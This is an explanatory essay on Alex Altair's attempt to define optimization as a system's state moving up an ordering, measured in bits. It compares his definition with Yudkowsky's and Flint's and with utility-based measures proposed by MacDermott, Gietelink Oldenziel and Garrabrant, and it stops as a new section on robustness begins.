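# Alex Altair's formalization of optimization: measuring and detecting how far a system's state moves up an ordering

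## What counts as optimization: Yudkowsky, Flint and Altair

In mathematics and engineering, optimization usually means finding the best value of a function or the best design for a part. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that looks for exact definitions of words like "agent", use the term more widely, for any process that pushes a system's state in some direction instead of letting it drift. Examples include biological evolution, a farmer mending a tractor, and a computer searching for the minimum of a function. The field has no accepted formal definition of optimization in this wide sense. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, attempted one in a series of drafts posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. He treats optimization as something a whole physical system does when its state moves up a ranking of possible states, and he measures the movement in bits.

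Altair says at the top of each draft that it is unfinished. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), posted on 26 March, opens with a warning that it does not completely reflect his current best understanding. He posted it anyway because he had been working on it for too long and "the world is moving too quickly". *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) and *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) followed on 28 and 29 March, with a blunter warning that much of the text will not make sense. The series contains definitions, toy examples and tests that someone could run, but no theorems or experiments. In places, a bracketed "TODO" marks a missing picture or calculation.

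Two months later, in a comment under another LessWrong post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Altair said he seemed to have stopped writing and editing the series but was still working on the project. He was thinking of presenting the idea differently, and he wanted more formal results. He later started a small research group called Dovetail, and in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) he wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

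### A crater under fog

Altair's simplest example is a barren planet he calls Dynasys, where fog hides the surface. Many simple probes land all over the planet, but they usually end up far from where they touched down and close to one another. This happens because huge craters cover the planet, and the probes roll down the sides and come to rest near the bottom.

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment. For the crater, that means the shape of the ground plus the position and speed of the probe. A *dynamical system* is a set of states together with a fixed rule for which state follows which. Here the rule is Newtonian mechanics with a rough treatment of bounces. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given starting state. Because the rule is deterministic, each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

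A *state ordering* ranks all the states from worse to better by some criterion. In the crater, the lower the probe, the higher the state ranks. Positions at the same depth on opposite walls rank equally. An ordering doesn't specify how much better one state is than another. It ranks the crater floor above a ledge halfway down, and the ledge above the rim, but doesn't define which of those two steps is the bigger improvement.

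A state's rank also doesn't depend on what the state will lead to. Altair's second example is a rocket that carries samples from Dynasys back to Earth, with an ordering that ranks states only by whether the samples are safely on Earth. A state with the samples in a working rocket on the launch pad therefore ranks no higher than one where they blew up after launch.

The remaining ingredient is the *prior*, a probability distribution over states that represents what an observer expected. An observer who knows only that Dynasys is roughly a sphere would expect a probe to stay about where it landed, with a small chance of shifting a little and a much smaller chance of travelling far. That observer would be very surprised to find the probe at the bottom of a crater miles from its landing site. An observer with a map of the craters wouldn't be surprised at all, since things roll downhill, so Altair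 included fog in the example to hide the craters.

### Yudkowsky: a good outcome that chance would not produce

The idea of combining a ranking with a probability comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. His *Optimization* (2008) starts from a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car, and most of those that would are worse for the driver than the actual Corolla. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, almost always leaves a Corolla without air conditioning. So the arrangements at least as good as the actual Corolla are a minute fraction of all arrangements, and random shuffling would almost never produce one. The Corolla need not be the best possible car for this to hold.

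Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008) puts the general point in terms of surprise. If you would be very surprised to see an outcome ranked this high or higher without an optimization process, the outcome is strong evidence that one produced it.

The ranking in Yudkowsky's version is a *preference* ordering, and it belongs to a "mind or mindlike process". The preference can be implicit, and natural selection counts as mindlike. But he thinks it is only worth describing a system this way if doing so helps predict what the system will do. It is much easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves, so thinking about its goal helps. With a billiards table, you normally cannot predict where the balls will stop without following every collision. And if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing, because "it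 always lands heads" already predicts the result.

### Flint: a tendency that survives interference

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines optimization without referring to a mind. In his definition, an optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the *target set*) from anywhere in a larger set (the *basin of attraction*), and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. Flint looks at the whole system, so he treats a team of builders, their materials and the construction site, for example, as one system. He does not assume that an optimizing system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

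His best example is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two. The program starts with an estimate *x* of 1 and adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. On each pass it computes the slope of that function at *x* and moves *x* a small step downhill. The slope at 1 is −4 and the step size is 0.001, so the first pass moves the estimate to 1.004, and later passes bring it to about 1.41421. If someone stops the program midway with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with another number, the next pass starts correcting from that number, and given enough time the program prints the same result as before. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

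Flint gives the basin of attraction as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad for the code he prints. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If it is overwritten with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stays there. If it is overwritten with anything above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last. These cases don't contradict his definition, since Flint insists that every basin has an edge, but they show that finding the edge takes work even for a toy program.

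Flint's contrast cases are a billiard table and a satellite. Left alone, moving billiard balls will come to rest somewhere. Reach in and shift one of them by a few inches, though, and they will probably come to rest somewhere quite different, so there is no fixed target that the table heads for regardless. A satellite is much less chaotic but fails as well: nudge it and it follows a new orbit, with no tendency to return to the old one. (Later in the essay Flint lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, one kind of target set. That seems to be a slip. A limit cycle of the kind he needs would pull nearby trajectories in, which is exactly what he has just said an orbit does not do.)

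Flint also contrasts his test for optimization with Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final configuration is, while Flint looks at whether the system would still get there after a disturbance.

### Altair: the state moves up an ordering

Altair's definition is shorter than either. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says optimization is "when a system's state moves up an ordering". This doesn't require anyone to want the better states, or anything inside the system to represent a goal. The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by contrast, counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for whatever scores well on an explicitly represented objective. Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because it suggests an agent with the preference in its head.

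In those comments Altair was answering a worry about Yudkowsky's approach. If optimization is a matter of surprise, then someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by it, so nothing would be an optimizer to that person. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's number measures how much optimization is happening and should not also serve as the definition, just as objects have length but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. Knowing more about a system can change the measured amount of optimization without changing whether the system's state moved up the ordering.

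Whoever measures the optimization supplies the ordering. Altair doesn't rule out any ordering, because for any criterion one can imagine a process that improves the state by that criterion. But this means one could choose an ordering after the fact that ranks whatever happened at the top. Altair's third draft is largely about this problem.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair describes optimization as a system's state getting steered into a smaller region of the possible states. This popular picture does not quite match the definition above. It fits the cluster of probes very well, because they start out all over the planet and finish in a few small patches, so an observer's probability distribution over a probe's location goes from spread out to concentrated. It is also close to Flint's definition, in which the target set is small compared with the basin.

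But a single probe lands at one point and stops at one point, and a point can't shrink. Altair works in deterministic settings with "just a single trajectory", which he names as a difference between his approach and Flint's. He uses probability only to measure how surprising it is to find a state this high in the ordering.

A group of probes can move up an ordering without getting any closer together. For example, if every probe slides exactly a hundred metres down a long, even slope and stops, each one has moved up the ordering "lower is better", but the group is as scattered as before.

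### The crater under each definition

Flint's definition is the easiest to apply to the crater, since a ball in a valley is one of his own examples. The basin is everything inside the rim, and the target set is the bottom. A rolling probe still reaches the bottom if it is pushed sideways. The system therefore counts as optimization, with or without the fog, but only weakly, because it tolerates few kinds of disturbance. A cube in place of the ball, for example, would stay put.

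For Yudkowsky, whether the crater counts as optimizing depends on the fog. One can treat "lower is better" as the crater's implicit preference, although calling a crater mindlike is a stretch, and a probe at the bottom is then a high-ranking and improbable outcome. For an observer above the fog, "probes end up in these few places" may be the best prediction available. Once the observer has a map, "things roll downhill" is enough to predict where the probes end up, and the crater looks a lot like the coin that always lands heads.

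Altair counts the crater as optimizing because the probe's state moves up the ordering. A map would lower the number of bits, but the probe would still have gone down.

All three definitions can be made to agree on the ordinary crater, though Yudkowsky's has to be stretched somewhat. They disagree on less ordinary cases, such as a probe that happens to land exactly at the bottom and stays there. By Yudkowsky's measure, the outcome scores as high as if the probe had rolled there from the rim. Flint would still call the crater an optimizing system, because it tends to bring probes to the bottom even though this one started there. For Altair, no optimization took place after the landing, because the state didn't change.

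If a freak gust blows a probe on flat ground into a ditch, the probe's state has moved up the ordering, so Altair has to count this as optimization. Flint doesn't, because a probe that started a little to the left would have missed the ditch. Altair also has to count the billiard table if the ordering happens to favour the spot where the balls stop. In these cases, Flint's definition seems closer to what most people mean by "optimization". Altair's is simpler and applies to one run of one system, but it leaves out reliability, which he later has to add as a separate measurement.

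### Why optimization before agents

A reader of the introduction objected that a solar flare would probably qualify as an optimization process. Altair more or less agreed. He intends optimization to be a weaker notion than agency, so it includes balls rolling into basins, and agents are a special kind of optimizer. In *Defining optimization*, his page on Dovetail's wiki, he accepts that simple systems that settle into a target set are optimizers, though boring ones, and says that agents are the interesting class.

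Altair thinks agents, unlike craters, need a *utility function* to choose between actions with uncertain results. A utility function assigns numbers to states that specify how much better one is than another. His example has five states in the order A < B < C < D < E, and an agent in state C with two possible actions. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone isn't enough to choose between them. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions average 2.4 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If E is worth 5 instead, the second action averages 3 and is the better choice. Altair thinks gradient descent, the downhill stepping in Flint's program, doesn't need a utility function because it just follows the slope. He thinks natural selection doesn't need one either, because it is just a process in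 which mutations arise and some die out.

Some commenters in that discussion questioned the line he draws. One pointed out that gradient descent counts as an agent under another definition in the literature, and Altair answered that he was using the word differently. Another suggested that weights might be appropriate even for a hillside, if a ball gets stuck in the large hole ten times as often as in the small one. Altair said he had never needed weights to understand optimization, but he was "not totally confident" that nobody could describe gradient descent or natural selection as calculating an expected utility. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), which came out of a research camp and acknowledges discussions with Altair, argues that a definition with only an ordering is quite limiting.

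Altair starts with optimization even though he expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents. Successful agents are optimizers, so a way of detecting optimization would be a first step towards detecting agents, as he notes in *Defining agents*, another page of the wiki. He also suspects that the people who study agents directly would find things a lot clearer if they first agreed on a framework for optimization, which is simpler.

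## Calculating the bits of optimization

Altair's procedure starts with a choice of possible states, an ordering and a prior. The rest is only a sum and a logarithm. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* works through the calculation for toy systems and notes that realistic ones would take a lot of computation.

The model of the states needs to include only the details that affect the system's behaviour. Modelling a rocket therefore requires much more detail than modelling the crater, including the chemistry of the fuel, the electronics, the launch site, the gravity of the bodies the rocket passes, and micrometeorites.

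The ordering must rank any two states against each other, because otherwise we couldn't always tell whether a process that moved the system from one state to another had moved it up the ordering. States can be tied. In practice, people write down a rule, such as "less error is better", rather than a list of every state. If the rule assigns a number to each state, only the order of the numbers matters, so multiplying them all by 3 and adding 5 doesn't change the bits of optimization.

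Someone who knows nothing about the system can use a prior that treats all states as equally likely. Someone who knows a little can use the maximum entropy distribution, which is the most spread-out distribution that fits what they know.

### The score of one state

Let *p*<sub>*x*</sub> be the prior probability of all the states ranked at least as high as *x*, including *x* itself. The absolute optimization of *x* is then

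log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>*x*</sub>)

Each extra bit halves the total prior probability of the states at least as good as the system's state. The formula is from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, in Altair's notation.

Altair's first example has eight equally likely states, ranked from *x*<sub>0</sub> (worst) to *x*<sub>7</sub> (best) with no ties.

| State | *p*<sub>*x*</sub> | Absolute optimization (bits) |
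|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>0</sub> | 8/8 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| *x*<sub>4</sub> | 4/8 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>5</sub> | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| *x*<sub>6</sub> | 2/8 | 2 |
| *x*<sub>7</sub> | 1/8 | 3 |

His other example also has eight equally likely states, but with ties. Someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible.

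| Heads | States | *p*<sub>*x*</sub> | Absolute optimization (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 8/8 | 0 |
| 1 | TTH, THT, HTT | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 4/8 | 1 |
| 3 | HHH | 1/8 | 3 |

Throwing two heads with three coins scores one bit, because half of all possible throws have at least two heads. Throwing all heads with *N* coins scores *N* bits.

The worst state scores zero, so a state picked at random nearly always scores above zero. For the eight ranked states, the average is 1.09 bits even without any optimization. Altair says in a footnote that he isn't sure how he feels about this, since intuitively an average state should score zero and the worst state should score below zero. He compares absolute optimization to voltage, where only the difference between two points is meaningful and people choose a zero point to make the accounting easier.

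One reader asked what happens when every individual state has probability zero, as with a random number between 0 and 1. This causes no trouble, because *p*<sub>*x*</sub> is the probability of a whole range. If higher numbers rank higher and all are equally likely, landing on 0.75 scores two bits. Only landing on exactly 1 scores infinitely many. (Altair's reply puts the infinite score at 0, which would be right if lower numbers ranked higher.)

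### The score of a move

Altair defines optimization as movement up an ordering, so the number he mostly cares about is a difference. The relative optimization of a later state *y*, given an earlier state *x*, is the absolute optimization of *y* minus that of *x*, which simplifies to

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>*x*</sub>/*p*<sub>*y*</sub>)

With the eight ranked states, going from *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub> scores log<sub>2</sub>(6/3), or 1 bit. Going back down scores −1. Staying put scores 0, as does moving between tied states. Scores for successive steps add up, so if the system then goes from *x*<sub>5</sub> to *x*<sub>7</sub>, which scores 1.58 bits, the total from *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>7</sub> is 2.58. Moving up scores more than zero, provided the prior gives the lower state some probability.

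The number of bits gained by moving up one rank varies. The step from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>1</sub> adds 0.19 bits, while the step from *x*<sub>6</sub> to *x*<sub>7</sub> adds 1 bit, because the last step halves the remaining probability and the first reduces it only slightly.

All this assumes one prior throughout. Altair allows the prior to change over time, since an observer may expect the system to drift, but warns that the identities then no longer hold in general. Suppose an observer starts with all eight states equally likely, and expects that by some later time only the top four will be possible, each equally likely. A system that stays in *x*<sub>4</sub> scores 1 bit under the early prior and 0 under the later one, so doing nothing counts as −1 bit. Reversing a move no longer flips the sign either. Going from *x*<sub>4</sub> to *x*<sub>6</sub> scores 0, while going back scores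 −2 if the prior changes in the same way during that move. Steps still add up if each state keeps the prior for its own moment, but the other two properties require a fixed prior.

### The rocket

The ordering for Altair's sample-return rocket has only two classes. Every state in which the samples aren't safely on Earth ties for last place, so *p*<sub>*x*</sub> is 1 and the score is zero. The score therefore stays at zero from launch until the samples arrive safely, then jumps to its full value.

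The number may not track progress, because the ordering doesn't rank a state higher for being likely to lead to a better one. Altair points out that one could calculate that likelihood, but doing so already requires a ranking of the states. A finer ordering could rank the return of some of the samples above the return of none, but that wouldn't help much during the flight, when none of them are back.

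The number of bits counted on arrival depends on the prior. Altair suggests several priors but doesn't work any out. An observer who knows nothing could use a uniform prior over a region of space that contains both planets. As a rough illustration, suppose Dynasys is 225 million kilometres away (about the average distance to Mars), the region is a ball of that radius around Earth, and "safely on Earth" means within a kilometre of the surface. Arrival then counts as about 56 bits. An observer who knows how much energy the fuel will release could instead spread the probability over all outcomes that release that much energy, or over all orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. If one in a million of those orbits ended on Earth, arrival would count as 20 bits. For an observer who trusted the engineers and expected a safe return with 90% probability, the same flight would count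 as 0.15 bits.

Altair accepts this. He writes that there is "not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization" and that the answer depends on what one cares about measuring against. A number of bits is therefore not much use without the prior. Whether a measure of optimization should depend on an observer's knowledge at all is a separate dispute, about baselines.

### What a ranking leaves out

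The bits depend only on the ranking and the prior, so they can't reflect how much better one state is than another. An older LessWrong post, *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that the number measures how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. The post argues that we shouldn't fear an AI if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to come up with than the human one but only slightly better.

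A commenter there replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. Suppose all solutions have a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit gets you to 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That's a fair reply, but it means you need to know the values as well as the bits to tell whether a high score matters.

Altair leaves such values to the study of agents. Agents need them to make choices like the one in his five-state example, between a cautious action (30% chance of B, 70% chance of D) and a bold one (40% chance of A, 60% chance of E).

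Bits of optimization are a poor substitute for utilities because they measure how rare a state is, and there is no reason for a state's value to be proportional to its rarity. If bits are used as utilities, the preferred action can change with the observer's prior, even when the agent and its options stay the same. If the five states are equally likely under the prior, the cautious action averages 1.02 bits and the bold one 1.39, so the bold action is preferred. With a prior of 3/4 on A and 1/16 on each of the others, the cautious action averages 2.7 bits and the bold one 2.4, so the cautious action is preferred.

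*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers making this conversion anyway and adding up the expected bits over time to compare agents in an uncertain environment, but notes that this is ordinary reward maximization, so it is hard to see what purpose the ordering serves. Altair commented on that post that he would never add up scores along a trajectory, because how good the earlier states were no longer matters once you know how good the later state is. His reply addresses adding over time, but not how to compare two gambles at a single moment.

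### Attempts to use utilities instead

Altair had tried using utilities to measure optimization himself, in *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). It bothered him that two processes could reach equally good outcomes and beat the same fraction of the alternatives, even though one of them missed possibilities that were enormously better. Both processes get the same number of bits, although the one that missed those possibilities seems less impressive.

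So he looked for a formula based on expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimizers improve themselves and get increasing returns. The rate of change of expected utility fails this last condition, because a constant rate means linear growth. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth but gets the sign wrong when expected utility is negative, so a fall from −10 to −11 counts as positive. He therefore divided by the *absolute value* of expected utility instead. He didn't much like using an absolute value, and the formula is undefined when expected utility is zero.

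The worse problem is that utilities have no natural zero. In standard decision theory, adding the same constant to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. If an action raises expected utility from 2 to 3, the single-step version of Altair's formula gives 0.5. Adding 100 to every utility lowers that action's score to about 0.01. Altair saw this and tried to argue that having no resources might be a real zero, but he admitted that this would require more than the standard theory of utility contains.

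In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that gives more credit for achieving the second-best of three outcomes when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. They tried replacing Yudkowsky's shares of probability with shares of expected utility, measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome.

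If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best one supplies 4/7 of the total utility, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, because the best outcome now supplies 1004/3007 of the total, measured from the new minimum. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rightly rejected the measure because of this sensitivity, but they got the direction of the effect wrong. A bad enough impossible outcome pushes the score towards Yudkowsky's original number, which here is also 1.58, whereas they say it makes the score arbitrarily low.

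### Six conditions and what satisfies them

Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), writes down what a utility-based measure ought to satisfy. The measure takes a baseline distribution over outcomes (what would happen without the action), the distribution that the action produces, and a utility function. The conditions are:

- Continuity: small changes in any of these inputs make only small changes in the score.
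- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: an action that amounts to a random choice between two others scores the matching average of their scores.

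They add an informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird". Above all, it shouldn't be expected utility under another name.

A short proof shows that the six formal conditions lead back to expected utility. Convex-linearity makes an action's score an average of the scores of individual outcomes, and strict monotonicity makes this average rank all gambles as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the outcome scores must then equal the original utilities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The zero condition fixes the constant, so an action's score is its gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by some unit.

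The unit can depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways, so an interesting choice may still exist, though MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result "moderately strong evidence" that none does. They prove that the six conditions can hold together only in this form, rather than the impossibility suggested by the title.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six properties. The same three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, show that it violates strict monotonicity. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, while an even gamble between the best and the worst has 2. But the middle outcome scores only 0.58 bits, and the gamble scores half of 1.58, or 0.79. The gamble's chance at a rare outcome raises its score, and its chance at the worst outcome hardly lowers it. Altair's relative optimization would still rank the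 gamble higher, since it subtracts the same starting score from both.

The zero condition also fails, because leaving the baseline unchanged scores 0.72 bits on average. Continuity fails as well. If the worst outcome's utility rises from 0, the guaranteed middle outcome keeps its score of 0.58 bits until the two utilities tie at 3, when its score drops to zero.

Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His idea is to score an action by the least disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well in expected utility. The disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Formally, with *p* as the baseline, the score is the smallest value of

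D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

over all distributions *q* whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's. When an action lowers expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give it a negative score, equal to the least disturbance that would get back to the baseline's level.

For the guaranteed middle outcome, the nearest *q* with an expected utility of 3 puts 1/6 on the worst outcome, 1/3 on the middle and 1/2 on the best, so the action scores 0.14 bits. Guaranteeing the middle outcome is a far bigger change than that, but most of the change wasn't needed to reach an expected utility of 3. The even gamble falls below the baseline's expected utility of 2.33 and scores −0.02. The two actions are now ranked in the same order as their expected utilities.

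Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five conditions and isn't just expected utility, but it behaves oddly when an action makes the best outcome certain. The only *q* that does as well assigns zero probability to outcomes the baseline allowed, so the divergence is infinite. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1.58 bits in the same case.

### Two concepts or one

Altair replied that the impossibility result concerns a different concept. He thinks MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel are pursuing a real concept, but that "utility function" more or less names it already. Optimization, as he and Yudkowsky use the term, has nothing to do with utility functions, although maximizing a utility function is an instance of it with extra structure.

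This seems right about the proof. The zero condition and strict monotonicity both assume that optimization follows expected utility, which Altair denies. Another commenter challenged the same two conditions with the example of somebody who wants to maximize income and can either get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The commenter asked why the robbery should take less optimization power if the job pays more. The reply was that perhaps only *useful* optimization deserves credit. They disagree about whether the number should reflect how hard a result is to reach or how desirable it is, and no theorem will settle that.

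MacDermott later worked on a third quantity. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a utility function and ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues that utility, compared with guessing at random. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.28. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19.)

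They prove that shifting or rescaling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, so a measure can use utilities without depending on an arbitrary zero or unit. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because "it avoids cheese" predicts its behaviour just as well. The measure therefore doesn't satisfy strict monotonicity and isn't a replacement for Altair's. It also requires someone to identify which variables are the system's decisions, a step Altair's whole-system approach avoids.

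Altair's group has since become more explicit about what an ordering alone can show. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated page on the Dovetail wiki, argues for using orderings because theorems with fewer assumptions apply to more real systems. It says an ordering is enough to tell whether a trajectory is going up, but comparing the strength of two trajectories typically takes more structure, "like a probability measure, or even a utility function".

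Among the eight ranked states, a climb from *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>6</sub> contains the climb from *x*<sub>3</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub>, so it scores at least as many bits under any prior that gives every state some probability. When two climbs don't overlap, which one scores more can depend on the prior. With equal probabilities, going from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>3</sub> scores 0.68 bits and going from *x*<sub>5</sub> to *x*<sub>7</sub> scores 1.58. If the prior instead puts 93% on *x*<sub>0</sub> and 1% on each of the others, the first climb scores 4.32 bits and the second still scores 1.58.

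## Choosing a baseline, testing robustness and locating the optimizer

A high relative optimization doesn't always mean much, because some systems climb an ordering from almost any starting state. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair therefore subtracts the system's usual gain from a given trajectory's gain and calls the result *counterfactual optimization*.

Let *f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*) be the state that *x* turns into after time *t*, and let Ω(*f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*) | *x*) be the relative optimization of that move. Altair picks a set *X* of starting states, which could be all of them or a sample, and averages their gains:

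Ω<sub>avg</sub>(*X*, *t*) = (1/|*X*|) Σ<sub>*x*′ in *X*</sub> Ω(*f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*′) | *x*′)

The counterfactual optimization of the trajectory from *x* is then

Ω<sub>cf</sub>(*x*, *t*) = Ω(*f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*) | *x*) − Ω<sub>avg</sub>(*X*, *t*)

Altair gives no numerical example, so this one is not his. It uses the same eight equally likely states as before, with a rule that moves every state up one rank per step, except *x*<sub>7</sub>, which stays put. If *X* is all eight states, their gains after one step add up to 3 bits, an average of 0.375 bits per state.

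| Start | Gain (bits) | Counterfactual optimization (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>0</sub> | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| *x*<sub>4</sub> | 0.42 | +0.04 |
| *x*<sub>5</sub> | 0.58 | +0.21 |
| *x*<sub>6</sub> | 1 | +0.625 |
| *x*<sub>7</sub> | 0 | −0.375 |

All eight states obey the same rule, so the differences come only from where each trajectory starts. A step near the top is worth more bits, and *x*<sub>7</sub> can't move any higher. Subtracting the same average from every gain doesn't remove these differences. The subtraction also makes the scores average zero over *X*, so the measure can identify an unusual trajectory but can't show that the system as a whole moves its states upward, which this one clearly does.

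If the system allows it, a better *X* would contain only states that tie with *x* in the ordering but differ in other ways, such as equally messy rooms with and without a cleaner in them. The starting scores then cancel, and the result depends only on where the trajectories end.

In a bracketed note, Altair reminds himself to show that his subtraction is equivalent to updating the prior, but on the most obvious reading the two are not equivalent. Suppose the observer knows the rule and moves the prior along with the states, so that after one step *x*<sub>0</sub> has probability zero and *x*<sub>7</sub> has 2/8. Every start from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>6</sub> now scores zero. This seems more sensible, since none of them ends higher than the rule predicts. The start at *x*<sub>7</sub> scores −1, because the top state has become twice as likely.

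### Objections to baselines

A measure of optimization seems to need a baseline that accounts for what would have happened anyway. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a huge number of ways to break them. If all the outcomes count equally, anything that ranks them in this order looks like a superb optimizer, because the top outcome would happen regardless.

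In the same discussion, Garrett Baker worried that a fully informed observer would never be surprised and so would see no optimizers. He found it odd that an optimization algorithm you wrote yourself should stop being one because you know where it will land. He imagined someone defining atoms by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubted that this could lead to an atomic theory. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the similar problem of how improbable an asteroid collision was if astronomers could predict the asteroid's path years in advance.

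Altair replied that the bits measure optimization and don't define it. That allows optimizers to exist independently of an observer, but the amount of optimization still depends on the observer. Another commenter pointed out that length, which Altair had used as a comparison, seems to be a property of the object itself, while the bits seem to depend on how someone models it. Altair hoped that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description, would provide an objective alternative, but he was still working through the mathematics.

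A different reply uses a room-tidying robot. The owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. The robot tidies the room and scores log<sub>2</sub>(2048) = 11 bits. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't change this score, because the probability is about the room without the robot. The score rises if the owner becomes more confident that the room would have stayed messy, reaching 12 bits at 1 in 4,096. If the owner were certain, the score would be infinite, so full knowledge of the baseline also causes a problem, though a different one from the problem Baker described.

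A critic answered that only one course of events actually happens. Someone with all the information would know that the robot cleans the room, the critic argued, so the room without the robot is only imagined. The defender suggested a controlled experiment instead, with the same messy room set up twice, once with the robot and once without.

That works for a robot, which you can carry out of the room. But if the room is deterministic, repeating the experiment gives the same result every time, so it can show a difference but not a probability of 1 in 2,048. To get a probability, the experimenter has to vary the starting mess, which means choosing a set of starting states, as Altair does.

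Another commenter objected that the number of bits doesn't reflect how hard a result is to reach. Suppose one button gives you the best possible world and a button next to it gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Similarly, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, although it is worth the same to you in both places.

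A prior that fits the situation removes much of this problem. If each button is equally likely to be pressed, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0, and the rest of the credit for the best world goes to whoever wired up the button. The commenter anticipated this answer and said that working out the default distribution is then "the entire problem", meaning that you need to know what makes a taco unlikely in a desert before you can measure anything. Altair thought these problems were resolvable, but said that explaining how would basically mean writing out his whole sequence.

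Abram Demski, in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), made a more specific objection, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive. To score the friend's driving, you might compare it with turning at random at each junction. But that baseline doesn't match your beliefs, because you expect the car to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. To construct the baseline, you have to forget the friend's competence while keeping everything else you know about the world. Demski suspected that a general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", so you could use the measure to check agents you had already found, but not to find them.

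*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished online note, describes a similar dilemma. If the system includes the agent, the prior already accounts for the agent's effects. If it doesn't, you are intervening on the system and have to decide what replaces the agent.

Altair replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation. For the formal version, he would average over every possible trajectory of the whole system, including the friend's trip, which the many trajectories that climb less would outweigh. If most of them climbed as much, he added, the trip would "rightly not register as an optimizer". Demski still doubted that anyone could formalize the forgetting, though he agreed that Flint's whole-system approach does not require removing the agent.

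I think Altair's average answers Demski, but less straightforwardly than Altair suggests. In the eight-state example, nearly every trajectory moves up the ordering, and *x*<sub>6</sub> still registers as optimization. Someone also has to choose which starting states to average over and how to weight them.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

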